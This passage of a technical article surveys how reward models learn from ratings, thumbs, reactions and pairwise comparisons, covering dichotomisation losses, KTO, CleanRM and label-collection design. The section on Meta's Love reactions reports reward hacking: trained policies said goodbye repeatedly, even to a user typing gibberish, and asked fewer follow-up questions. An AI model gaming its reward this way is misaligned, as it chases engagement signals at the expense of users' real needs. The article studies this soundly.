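The first four figures for normal noise are Cohen's, for splits at the mean and at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations from it. The two noise assumptions lead to similar conclusions in the middle of the table. At 98%, the label has lost most of its value under either assumption, but the two figures differ by a factor of two. Nobody knows the exact shape of raters' noise that far out, so the 6% is only a rough figure.

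Cohen shows that splitting one variable at the mean loses as much statistical power as discarding 38% of the cases. With a true correlation of 0.3 and 80 cases, a study has a 78% chance of detecting the correlation. Splitting the variable lowers that chance to 57%, the same as using 50 cases without a split. A split one standard deviation from the mean is equivalent to discarding about 55% of the cases. Cohen criticises market researchers for separating the "top box", the most favourable answer on a scale, from all other answers, as a top-or-not label does. The cut-off that loses the least information depends on where the outputs lie on the scale.

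Medical researchers often fail to make up for the information lost by dichotomising. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) describes a study of 21,435 randomised trials that Erik did with the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell. Two thirds of the trials had a yes/no outcome. These trials had more participants on average than trials with a numerical outcome, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. This is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dichotomising, because some of the outcomes really are binary and the two kinds of trial may differ in other ways.

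A commenter on Erik's post objects that these calculations assume equally large noise in every group, and the objection also applies to ratings. Suppose two answers have the same average appeal, but one divides opinion, so its perceived values have twice the standard deviation. If the threshold for the top score is above the average by half the smaller standard deviation, 31% of raters give the uncontroversial answer the top score and 40% give it to the divisive one. A reward model trained on top-or-not labels would learn to prefer the divisive answer. Erik replies that whether such a difference is spurious is partly a matter of opinion. Someone who wants as many delighted users as possible might be happy with it, but it isn't a difference in average quality.

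### What a comparison adds

A comparison is a yes/no label in which the other answer takes the place of the threshold. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its Fisher information about the gap between the two scores is

I = p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the rater prefers the first answer. The information is largest at a tie, where it is 0.25. With a gap of one point it is 0.197, and when 98% of raters would prefer the same answer, it is 0.020. Two excellent answers of similar quality therefore make an informative pair, even though both are far above the last threshold of the rating scale.

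Putting a close pair in order takes many comparisons, even though each one gives a lot of information about the gap. If the true gap is one point, it takes about 20 comparisons for the estimated gap to be two standard errors from zero, and if the true gap is 0.2, it takes about 400. The formula also assumes that raters read both answers. A 50:50 split between careful raters is good evidence that the answers are close, but careless raters would produce the same split for any pair. These problems are among the reasons developers often drop near-ties.

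Whether one comparison tells us more about the gap between two answers than one rating of each depends on the noise. The variances of independent estimates add, so if the two ratings give information I_A and I_B about their own answers, together they give 1/(1/I_A + 1/I_B) about the gap. The next table uses the thresholds from the bread example and pairs of answers that are one point apart. In the third column, raters perceive the difference directly, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In the last column, they perceive each answer separately, with the usual rating noise.

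| Latent qualities | One rating of each | One comparison, noise added once | One comparison, noise added to each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 (middle of the scale) | 0.154 | 0.197 | 0.102 |
| 2.5 and 3.5 (near the top) | 0.069 | 0.197 | 0.102 |

In the middle of the scale, which method is better depends on the noise assumption. Near the top, comparisons are better under both assumptions, by a factor of 2.9 or 1.5, so the case for them is strongest when ratings cluster there.

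### Comparing or scoring

Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, which suggests that scores are always at least as good as comparisons. This reasoning matches the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data can't add information about the thing they measure. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether the reasoning applies to people. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with 100 participants in each. All participants in an experiment got the same questions, but each was randomly assigned either to answer with numbers or to choose the larger item in each pair.

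The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and tallied the errors, counting each tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those two tasks the "error" is how often participants disagreed with each other. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
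| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate and faster in all seven tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one in their heads. The theorem is sound, but it covers only comparisons calculated from existing scores. A person who looks at two circles side by side is making a new measurement. The two tasks closest to judging AI outputs, taglines and search results, had some of the smallest differences. Some of the time saved may also come from giving one answer instead of two. Still,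 the results favour the third column of the previous table over the last one.

Fewer errors per comparison don't settle the matter, because a score can carry more than a yes or no. Shah and colleagues therefore also compare the two methods in theory, assuming that scores are unrounded and that all noise is normal. Suppose people make n judgements, spread evenly over d items. When they give scores with noise variance σ_c², the mean squared error per item is

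dσ_c²/n

When they make comparisons with noise variance σ_o², the worst-case error of the best method lies between

0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n

where κ shrinks as the range of qualities grows relative to the noise, and never exceeds 0.25. Both errors depend on n and d in the same way. Collecting more data or adding more items therefore doesn't change which method is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) likewise bases the choice only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities.

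These bounds are too far apart to decide most real cases. Even with κ at 0.25, comparing is sure to be better only if the standard deviation of the scoring noise is at least nine times that of the comparison noise, and scoring is sure to be better only if the scoring noise's standard deviation is about 70 times smaller than the comparison noise's. The model also puts no ceiling on scores, which makes scoring look better than it would on a five-point scale. Shah and colleagues give more useful practical advice, which is to try both methods on a few items with known answers and measure the noise. For AI outputs, those items could be pairs in which an expert has clearly improved one version.

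### Graded preferences

Raters can also say how much better one answer is. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the team behind Meta's Llama 3 models collected four levels of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". In training they treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues propose to keep everything by turning each label into a number Z between 0 and 1. "Better" becomes 1, "same" 0.5, "worse" 0, and "slightly better" something like 0.75. The loss is

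L = −Z log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − Z) log σ(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers. When Z is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Their theorem assumes only that, for every pair, the average of Z over raters equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Suppose that share is 80%. With yes/no comparisons, Z is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.16. If raters can also call a tie, which counts as 0.5, the average is still 0.8 when 60% choose "better" and 40% choose "same", but the variance is only 0.06. If everyone chose an option worth exactly 0.8, the variance would be zero. The average loss is the same in all three cases, but a finite sample of graded labels contains less noise than one of yes/no labels.

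Liu and colleagues state the benefit in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. Low complexity limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. They prove that graded labels that satisfy the assumption never have higher complexity than yes/no labels. The theorem tightens a bound, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular reward model will be more accurate.

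Liu and colleagues used simulated labels in their experiments. They took the "true" preference shares from a reward model with 27 billion parameters and drew yes/no, three-level and five-level labels from them, so that the assumption held exactly. They then trained two small models on each kind of label and on the true shares, and averaged five runs. On RewardBench, the smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, reached an accuracy of 76.7% with yes/no labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the true shares. The figures for Gemma 2 2B, in the same order, were 82.4%, 85.8%, 85.8% and 87.0%. Most of the gain came from adding the tie as a third level. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all the differences were under one percentage point, about the size of the variation between runs.

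A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 but replaced some of them with ties. With up to 75% ties, RewardBench accuracy stayed within about two points of the result without ties, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. With only ties, the models could minimize the loss by giving every answer the same score, and accuracy fell to 44% and 49%. Ties had a much clearer effect on overconfidence. Without them, Gemma's average loss against the true preference shares was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 a model gets by predicting a 50/50 split for every pair. With 25% ties, it was 0.60.

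Human raters may not satisfy the assumption. If 95% of people prefer an answer but cautious raters all call it "slightly better", the average is 0.75. The reward model then learns a gap of 1.1 points instead of 2.9, though it still gets the order right. The order can reverse when some raters feel more strongly than others. If 60% of raters find A slightly better (0.75) and 40% find B much better (0), the average is 0.45, so the model ranks B first even though most raters prefer A. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Raters would then have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own. The experiments had no human raters, so they can't show how well people would do this.

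## Learning from thumbs, reactions and ratings cut into yes or no

Yes/no labels arise in two ways. Some people only give a thumbs up or a heart, so no finer judgement exists. Others give a rating, which an analyst later converts to yes or no by choosing a cut-off. If the analyst has kept the ratings, they can move the cut-off or return to the full scale. With only thumbs and reactions, they can't do either and must instead work out what both a label and a missing label mean.

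Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, collected yes/no labels from the start. Raters saw three images made from the same prompt, such as "Two green dogs on the table", and marked each one good or bad depending on whether it matched the prompt. They could skip images that were hard to judge, and the team left those out of training. The skip option kept "bad" separate from "no answer", which reactions in a chat app don't do. In the final dataset, which the team balanced between the two classes, 46.5% of 27,528 images were good, 48.5% bad and 5.0% skipped. The team chose yes/no labels because their prompts had clear criteria, and they expected rankings to work better for artistic or open-ended prompts.

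### Choosing the cut-off

On a 1-to-5 scale, counting a 4 or 5 as "yes" keeps the difference between a 3 and a 4 but erases the difference between a 4 and a 5. Counting only a 5 as "yes" keeps the difference between a 4 and a 5 but treats a 4 the same as a 3 or even a 1. The table shows the chance that two answers one point apart get different labels, using the thresholds from the bread example, where a 4 starts at 0.0 and a 5 at 1.5.

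| Latent qualities | "4 or 5" counts as yes | "5 only" counts as yes |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 and −1.5 (poor) | 23% | 6% |
| −0.5 and 0.5 (middling) | 53% | 32% |
| 2.5 and 3.5 (excellent) | 10% | 32% |

Counting only a 5 as a yes loses almost no information for the excellent pair, whose full ratings differ 34% of the time. For the poor pair, it loses most of the information that counting either a 4 or a 5 as a yes would have kept.

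When the two labels differ, the better answer is the one that passes 73% of the time in every cell of the table. With logistic noise, the odds that an answer of quality q passes a threshold t are e^(q − t). The chance that only the better answer passes, divided by the chance that only the worse one does, equals the ratio of their odds. The threshold cancels, leaving e raised to the difference in quality, here 2.7 to 1. Moving the threshold therefore changes how often the labels differ, but not how reliable they are when they do.

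A reasonable rule is to choose the yes-or-no cut-off that most often gives different labels to two outputs for the same prompt, using pairs like those the reward model will have to rank. For a single output, the better cut-off is the one that brings the share of yes labels closer to 50%. For example, if 2% of ratings are 1, 3% are 2, 7% are 3, 18% are 4 and 70% are 5, counting both 4 and 5 as yes gives 88% yes labels, while counting only 5 gives 70%. Two outputs drawn at random would get different labels 21% of the time with the first cut-off and 42% with the second. Their full ratings would differ 47% of the time.

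Careless raters also make labels differ, so it's worth checking the winning cut-off on pairs where an expert knows which output is better. The rule is also based only on ranking. This matters if the policy still produces some terrible answers, because "5 only" gives terrible and decent answers the same label, so the reward model isn't trained to score the terrible ones lower. As the policy improves, the best cut-off moves up the scale, which is one more reason to store the original ratings.

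*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for flagging incorrect responses. It defines "correct" with two cut-offs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. For one set of prompts, a response counts as correct if its ratings for helpfulness and instruction-following are both at least 4. For another, its ratings for honesty and truthfulness must both be 5. The different cut-offs make sense if a response rated 4 for helpfulness is good but one rated 4 for truthfulness contains something false. When a yes/no label is meant to mark errors, the cut-off should depend on what each rating means, even if most responses then fall on one side.

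GPT-4 gave the ratings in UltraFeedback, so these cut-offs are based on an AI's scoring, and people may score the same responses differently. Anyone reusing the cut-offs for human ratings could first have people rate a hundred or so of those responses and see which human rating corresponds to GPT-4's 5.

Dhillon and colleagues predicted whether a response was correct by applying the logistic function to an existing reward model's score. The result isn't a trustworthy probability of passing, because it stays the same wherever the cut-off is and Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. The paper's statistical guarantees hold even with a poor predictor. An analyst without such a guarantee should fit a small logistic regression from the scores to the yes/no labels, separately for each cut-off.

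### Meta's Love reactions

The most detailed public account of training on reactions is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It uses the "Love" reaction, a heart that people can give a Meta AI chatbot response by pressing and holding the response. Only about 0.1% of responses get this reaction. By the p(1 − p) formula, a label for whether a response got it carries about 1/250 as much information as a label that is equally likely to be yes or no.

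The team chose the Love reaction partly because it correlates with users coming back. Users whose share of Love reactions on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, so they don't prove that responses people love make them more likely to return.

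The reward model, P[Love], started from a language model with eight billion parameters. Han and colleagues trained it with binary cross-entropy on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They counted every response without a heart as a 0 and raised the share of positives to 10%. On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85, which means a response with a heart scored higher than one without in 85% of random pairs. Those pairs mostly come from different conversations, so part of the 85% may reflect which conversations attract hearts.

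They then tested whether P[Love] could predict how users would react to a new model. For ten versions of the chatbot's model, they averaged P[Love] over responses to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live rate of Love reactions. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. However, averages over thousands of responses can be accurate even if P[Love] often misjudges which of two responses to one prompt is better, and policy training depends on judging that correctly. Also, none of the ten versions had been trained on P[Love].

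For that training, the team combined P[Love] with a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model. They gave P[Love] a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and kept the weights of the other two at 0.7 and 0.3. Then they randomly assigned real users to the three resulting policies.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in live Love rate | Average P[Love] | Helpfulness score | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
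| 0 | – | 0.0221 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 0.0260 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 0.0293 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

These gains are relative to a very low rate of hearts. With a million prompts per policy, users would heart about 1,000 responses from the baseline, 1,097 from the middle policy and 1,280 from the last. The 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the interval treats all prompts as independent and many users presumably sent several. The evidence for the 28% gain is much stronger.

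The policies had learned to be warm and to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one when they end a conversation. The policy with the highest weight sometimes said farewell repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a policy exploits features that a reward model overvalues.

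The word "bye" accounts for little of the gain. The share of responses containing it rose by about two percentage points, and if each of those extra responses was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would raise the Love rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from other changes, such as the more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

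### Correcting for extra positives

A model that trains on data with 0.1% positives sees almost nothing but zeros, so raising the share of positives saves a lot of computation. It also changes what the scores mean. If an analyst keeps a fraction a of the positives and a fraction b of the negatives, the odds of a positive are multiplied by a/b for every response. The log-odds therefore shift by log(a/b). Going from 0.1% to 10% gives

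log(0.10/0.90) − log(0.001/0.999) = −2.20 + 6.91 = 4.71

so the odds are 111 times as high as in real traffic. To get true probabilities back, subtract 4.71 from the model's score before applying the logistic function.

| Probability from the resampled data | Probability in real traffic |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.89% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

As with Bradley-Terry scores, a constant shift affects neither the order of responses nor a policy that trains on the log-odds. It does affect a policy that trains on the uncorrected probabilities, because resampling can crowd the better responses together near 100%. Two responses with true chances of 10% and 20% appear as 92.5% and 96.5%, only four points apart, while two with true chances of 0.1% and 0.2% appear as 10% and 18%, eight points apart.

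Averaging uncorrected probabilities can rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose every response from policy X has a 0.1% chance of a Love reaction, while policy Y has a 0.02% chance on 99% of its responses and a 10% chance on the rest. Y gets more Love reactions overall, 0.12% against 0.10%, but in the resampled data X averages 10% and Y about 3%. Each probability therefore has to be corrected before averaging. Meta's averages seem to be uncorrected, since the baseline's 0.0221 is 22 times the actual rate of Love reactions. The correlation of 0.95 suggests that this did little harm there.

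For the shift to be constant, the sampling must also depend only on the label. If an analyst takes the extra positives mostly from companionship chats, the shift is larger for those chats than for others, and the order of responses can change.

### No reaction is not a "no"

Meta counted every response without a heart as a 0. Most people who like a response do nothing about it, so nearly all of those zeros are silence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a different team from the one behind HelpSteer, describe the problem with a simple model. A positive signal, such as a heart or a copied answer, appears only if the person both likes the response and acts on it:

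chance of a reaction = chance of liking × chance of reacting

The second factor is the chance that someone who likes the response reacts to it. Suppose 90% of people like a practical answer about tax, but only 0.05% of those react, while 60% like an affectionate farewell and 0.2% of those react. The reaction rates are 0.045% and 0.12%, so a reward model trained on reactions scores the farewell higher. A missing reaction is almost no evidence of dislike, because the share who liked the tax answer is still almost exactly 90% among people who didn't react to it.

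If the chance of reacting were the same for every response, reaction rates would still rank the responses correctly. A chance of reacting that depends only on the prompt also does little harm. For rare reactions, the log-odds are almost exactly log(liking) + log(reacting), so the second term is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels when the policy chooses among them. The ranking can be wrong when the response itself affects the chance of reacting. A farewell does this by creating a moment for people to leave a heart. Meta's reaction counts don't separate how much more people liked those messages from how much more likely they were to react to them.

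Wang and colleagues propose a method, ImplicitRM, that trains two models together, one for the chance of liking and one for the chance of reacting. A response with no reaction could belong to any of three groups, because the person may have disliked it, been inactive, or both. If the current estimates are 80% for liking and 30% for reacting, the three groups have these chances:

- liked, didn't react: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
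- disliked, would have reacted: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- disliked, wouldn't have reacted: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

Dividing 0.56 by the total of 0.76 gives 74%, so the liking model trains on the example as 74% yes and 26% no. Both models then update, and the process repeats.

Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are right, but reactions alone aren't enough to establish that they are. A liking rate of 80% with a reacting rate of 30% produces reactions 24% of the time, and so does a liking rate of 40% with a reacting rate of 60%. If the method starts from either pair of estimates, its updates don't change them. Separating the two rates requires something else, such as an assumption about which features influence each one. The team simulated the reactions on datasets that already had ratings, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for real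 users.

The most direct remedy is for the app to ask a random sample of users "Was this helpful?" and let them answer yes, no or skip. The answers can be used to estimate how often users like the responses, and comparing them with reactions to the same kind of response shows how the chance of reacting varies. People who skip the question may differ from those who answer, so developers need to check the response rate across types of conversation.

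### Noise that varies by example

Even an explicit yes or no can be wrong, and some labels are more likely to be wrong than others. If a user asks for a meeting at 10 AM and the response books it for 2 PM, nearly every rater will notice. If one response offers practical help and another offers sympathy, raters will disagree. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, give each example two error rates of its own. The first, μ, is the chance that a true yes appears as a no, and the second, ν, is the chance that a true no appears as a yes. If these rates are known, a corrected loss can undo the errors on average:

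```
L'(yes) = [(1 − ν)·L(yes) − μ·L(no)] / (1 − μ − ν)
L'(no)  = [(1 − μ)·L(no) − ν·L(yes)] / (1 − μ − ν)
```

L(yes) and L(no) are the ordinary losses for the two labels. For example, if μ = 0.2, ν = 0.1 and the reward model predicts a 90% chance of a yes, the ordinary losses are 0.105 for yes and 2.303 for no, and the corrected losses are −0.52 and 2.62. If the true label is yes, the recorded label is yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.52) + 0.2 × 2.62, or about 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss for the true label.

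The correction becomes erratic as μ + ν approaches 1. Missing reactions are the extreme case, because ν is zero and μ is close to 1. If one in 1,000 satisfied users reacts, the formula counts each reaction as 1,000 yes labels minus 999 no labels. The result is still correct on average, but a few accidental taps could dominate the training.

The error rates aren't known in practice, so Pan and colleagues estimate them from a small set of clean labels, which could come from experts or repeated ratings. A model first estimates μ and ν for every noisy example, and inverting the error process with these values gives an estimate of the example's true label. The method then matches noisy examples with clean ones so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. The mismatch is larger when two texts differ in meaning or their labels disagree. The model adjusts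 its estimates to reduce the total, so each noisy example learns mainly from clean examples about similar things.

They tested this on three datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. They converted the ratings to yes or no, set aside 5% as clean labels, and flipped some of the others, with a chance of flipping that varied by example. The table shows R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative R² means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average.

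| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the error rates vary made a large difference, at least when the simulated errors varied too. CleanRM's lead over the best competing method is much smaller and doesn't hold on every measure. On HelpSteer, CleanRM's mean absolute error was 0.163, while another method reached 0.076 without any clean labels.

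For someone with 20,000 thumbs, 5% means 1,000 careful labels, which could be worth collecting if many of the thumbs are wrong. They won't help when scores cluster at the top, because two excellent answers that both get a thumbs up are already labeled correctly. Pan and colleagues treat every disagreement as an error in recording one true preference. But in their own example, some people want practical help and others want sympathy, so the disagreements may be differences in taste rather than errors.

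### Single labels against comparisons

Thumbs and reactions usually come from separate conversations, so no two labels share a prompt. Training then has to separate the effect of a good response from the effect of an easy request. In an appendix, Han and colleagues measured how much this hurts a reward model. They took Anthropic's Helpful dataset, a public set of comparisons, and kept one randomly chosen response from each pair, labeled 1 if it had won its comparison and 0 if it had lost. They trained one reward model on these unpaired labels with binary cross-entropy and another on the original pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, then tested both on held-out comparisons.

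The model with unpaired labels was 3% less accurate. The gap shrank as training went on, and Han and colleagues describe it as marginal above 100,000 samples. So a large set of yes/no labels can train a model to rank responses, even without two responses to the same prompt.

The test conditions favored yes/no labels, however. The labels came from comparisons, so a 1 meant "better than another answer to this prompt". When both answers in a pair were excellent, the loser still counted as a 0, whereas a real user might have given both a thumbs up. Half of the labels were positive and none were missing, whereas with Love reactions only 0.1% were positive and an unknown number were missing. The experiment shows that losing the pairing has a small effect, but it doesn't measure the effect of scores clustering at the top or of users leaving no feedback.

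### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

It's also possible to skip the reward model and train the policy directly on yes/no labels. The best-known way to do this is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on prospect theory. This is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the quantity that rises or falls is

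r = log(chance of the output under the policy / chance under the starting model)

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the policy's own outputs. The loss for one example, as *SLIME* (2026) restates it, is

```
yes:  λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]
no:   λ_U · σ(β(r − z₀))
```

A yes label makes the output more probable relative to the reference point, and a no label makes it less probable. β sets how quickly the effect levels off. A developer can compensate for an uneven split by adjusting the weights λ_D for yes labels and λ_U for no labels. With ten no labels for every yes, making λ_D ten times λ_U gives the two groups equal total weight. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) interprets the two weights as different degrees of loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains.

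KTO resembles binary cross-entropy but responds differently to surprising labels. Suppose an output with r = −3, which the policy is 20 times less likely to produce than the starting model was, gets a thumbs up. With β and both weights set to 1 and z₀ set to 0, the gradient with respect to r has size 0.95 under cross-entropy but only 0.045 under KTO. At r = 0, the sizes are 0.50 and 0.25. KTO therefore largely ignores labels that conflict strongly with what the policy has already learned. This helps if the label was a mistake, but the policy may also miss a rare, valuable correction. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* derives a similar result for small yes/no classifiers, where KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression.

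Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons. For KTO, they split each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable example. KTO matched or beat DPO for models with one to 30 billion parameters, and still matched it with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. Splitting comparisons this way favours yes/no labels for the same reason as in Meta's appendix, though the researchers report that the source of the data doesn't explain KTO's success. They also caution that no single loss is best for every setting.

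The 90% figure applies when yes labels are scarce and the no labels are genuine. Data from a strong policy, by contrast, usually has many thumbs up and few thumbs down, and reaction data may lack genuine no labels entirely. As with binary cross-entropy, giving two bread answers a thumbs up each doesn't rank one above the other.

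## Collecting labels that separate good responses

When many pairs in a dataset have the same label for both responses, the remedy is to ask raters for something else. What to ask for depends on why the scores cluster.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the scale | Any decent output earns the top rating | Some writing and a pilot; old and new ratings no longer match |
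| Add raters | Noise hides a small difference in average ratings | Grows in proportion to the number of raters |
| Show outputs side by side | Raters miss small differences when they see one output at a time | Almost nothing, but each rating then depends on the neighbouring output |
| Ask for comparisons | Outputs lie above the last threshold, or raters are lenient | One judgement per pair, and no absolute level |
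| Ask about separate aspects | An overall rating hides differences in particular qualities | Up to one more judgement per aspect |

If the prompts are so easy that the outputs really are equally good, none of these changes will help, and the money is better spent on harder prompts.

### Rewording the scale

Many scales define the top rating by the absence of faults. For the bread question, a collector could instead have raters give a 3 to answers that are correct and clear, a 4 to those that also cover the obvious follow-up question, and a 5 to those they can't think of a useful way to improve. Answer A would then probably get a 3 and B a 4 or 5. In the threshold model, the new wording moves the thresholds up to where the outputs are.

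The clearest figures on rewording rating instructions come from a model judge rather than human raters. *CogEvol* (2026), a technical report from the company CogEvol and Tsinghua University, describes models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, rates the pages on six qualities. When its instructions didn't explain what an ordinary or a good page looks like, the model gave 91% of one generator's 500 pages the maximum of 5 for scientific correctness. When the instructions included descriptions of the ratings, only 3% got the maximum, and the mean fell from 4.88 to 3.54.

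Under the new instructions, much of the cluster moved from 5 to 4. The share of pages that got a 5 fell from 91% to 3%, but 65% still got a 4 or a 5, so about 62% got a 4. If the judge gives whole-number scores, two randomly chosen pages would have tied about 83% of the time before the change and roughly 45% after it. The new instructions therefore helped, but less than the drop in 5s suggests.

The team also compared the judge's overall scores with human ratings of 128 pages, to check that the new scores weren't just lower. The rank correlation rose from 0.672 to 0.741. With so few pages, each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.08. The team had also used agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate wordings, which tends to inflate the agreement measured for the chosen wording. Half of the pages came from a small model and half from a large one, so part of the correlation comes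 from separating weak pages from strong ones, which is easier than ranking the strong ones.

People may not respond to wording as a model does. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gave human raters and GPT-3.5-Turbo the same guidelines for a scale from 1 to 7, where a 7 meant the rater couldn't think of a way to improve the response. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a 7 to fewer than 5% of responses, but the human raters gave it to a large share of them. The split-rater test described earlier is therefore worth running before paying for a full set of labels. If the old ratings still matter, having raters score a hundred or so old outputs on the new scale will link the two scales.

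### Adding raters

Averaging more ratings can reveal a small difference near the ceiling, but it is expensive. Suppose that 95% of raters would give output C the top rating and 85% would give it to output D. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of ratings that each output needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

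where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. This comes to 7.84 × 0.175/0.01, or about 137 ratings of each output. Taking the lower ratings into account as well would hardly help, since they add less than 1% to the information in a top-or-not label here.

The ceiling accounts for most of the ratings needed. The latent gap between C and D is the difference in their log-odds, 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21. If the same gap were centered on the top threshold, so that 65% of raters gave one output the top rating and 35% gave it to the other, 42 ratings of each would be enough.

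With comparisons, the position on the scale doesn't matter. If raters perceive the gap with the same noise as a single output, σ(1.21), or 77%, will prefer C. The number of comparisons needed to distinguish this from an even split is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

which is about 25 when p is 0.77. A rater has to read two outputs for each comparison, but that is still only 50 readings, against 274 for the ratings. If noise affects each output separately, only 69% of raters will prefer C, and it takes about 51 comparisons.

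The gap between the number of ratings and comparisons needed grows as outputs improve. If 99.9% and 99.5% of raters would give two outputs the top rating, separating them would take about 2,900 ratings of each, but only 15 comparisons under the first noise assumption. Training data rarely require this much certainty about any one pair, because a reward model learns from thousands of pairs together. A test set may require it, because a wrong label counts against a model that ranks the pair correctly.

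When a collector adds raters, the same people should rate both outputs. Otherwise one output may get a higher average just because its raters were more lenient.

### Seven options and no tie

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had raters score both responses to a prompt, then choose one of seven options and write a justification. Six options covered either response being slightly better, better or much better than the other, and were coded from −3 to 3 with no zero. The seventh, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

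Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to make raters commit to a preference and look more closely at small differences. The guidelines also gave an order of priority for trade-offs, with instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity.

Three to five people judged most pairs. Before any filtering, their weighted kappa was 0.489, about the same as the 0.465 for HelpSteer2's unfiltered helpfulness ratings, so forcing raters to choose didn't make them agree much more. Kappa rose to 0.878 only because the team kept the three most similar votes for each pair, dropped pairs where those votes were still far apart, and then dropped those whose average rounded to zero.

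Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that raters can make finer distinctions by comparing responses than by scoring them on a five-point scale.

By a rough calculation, luck could produce most of that 45.5%. If raters chose at random between the two "slightly better" options, 25% of tied pairs would show a consistent preference with three raters, and all of them would with five, since at least three of five votes always match. If 80% of pairs had three raters and 20% had five, as in the earlier estimate for HelpSteer2, the total would be 40%. The 45.5% also covers ties at every rating, not just the top one.

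New raters could show how many of these preferences are real. If one new rater judged each of 200 pairs in which the first group preferred one response, the new votes would match the group's preference about half the time by chance. A match rate above 57% would be good evidence that some of the preferences are real.

Survey research gives some independent support for forced choices. Wang and colleagues cite a 2000 study by McCarty and Shrum in which people who had to rank personal values gave more differentiated answers and fewer extreme scores than people who rated them.

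### The same experts in both formats

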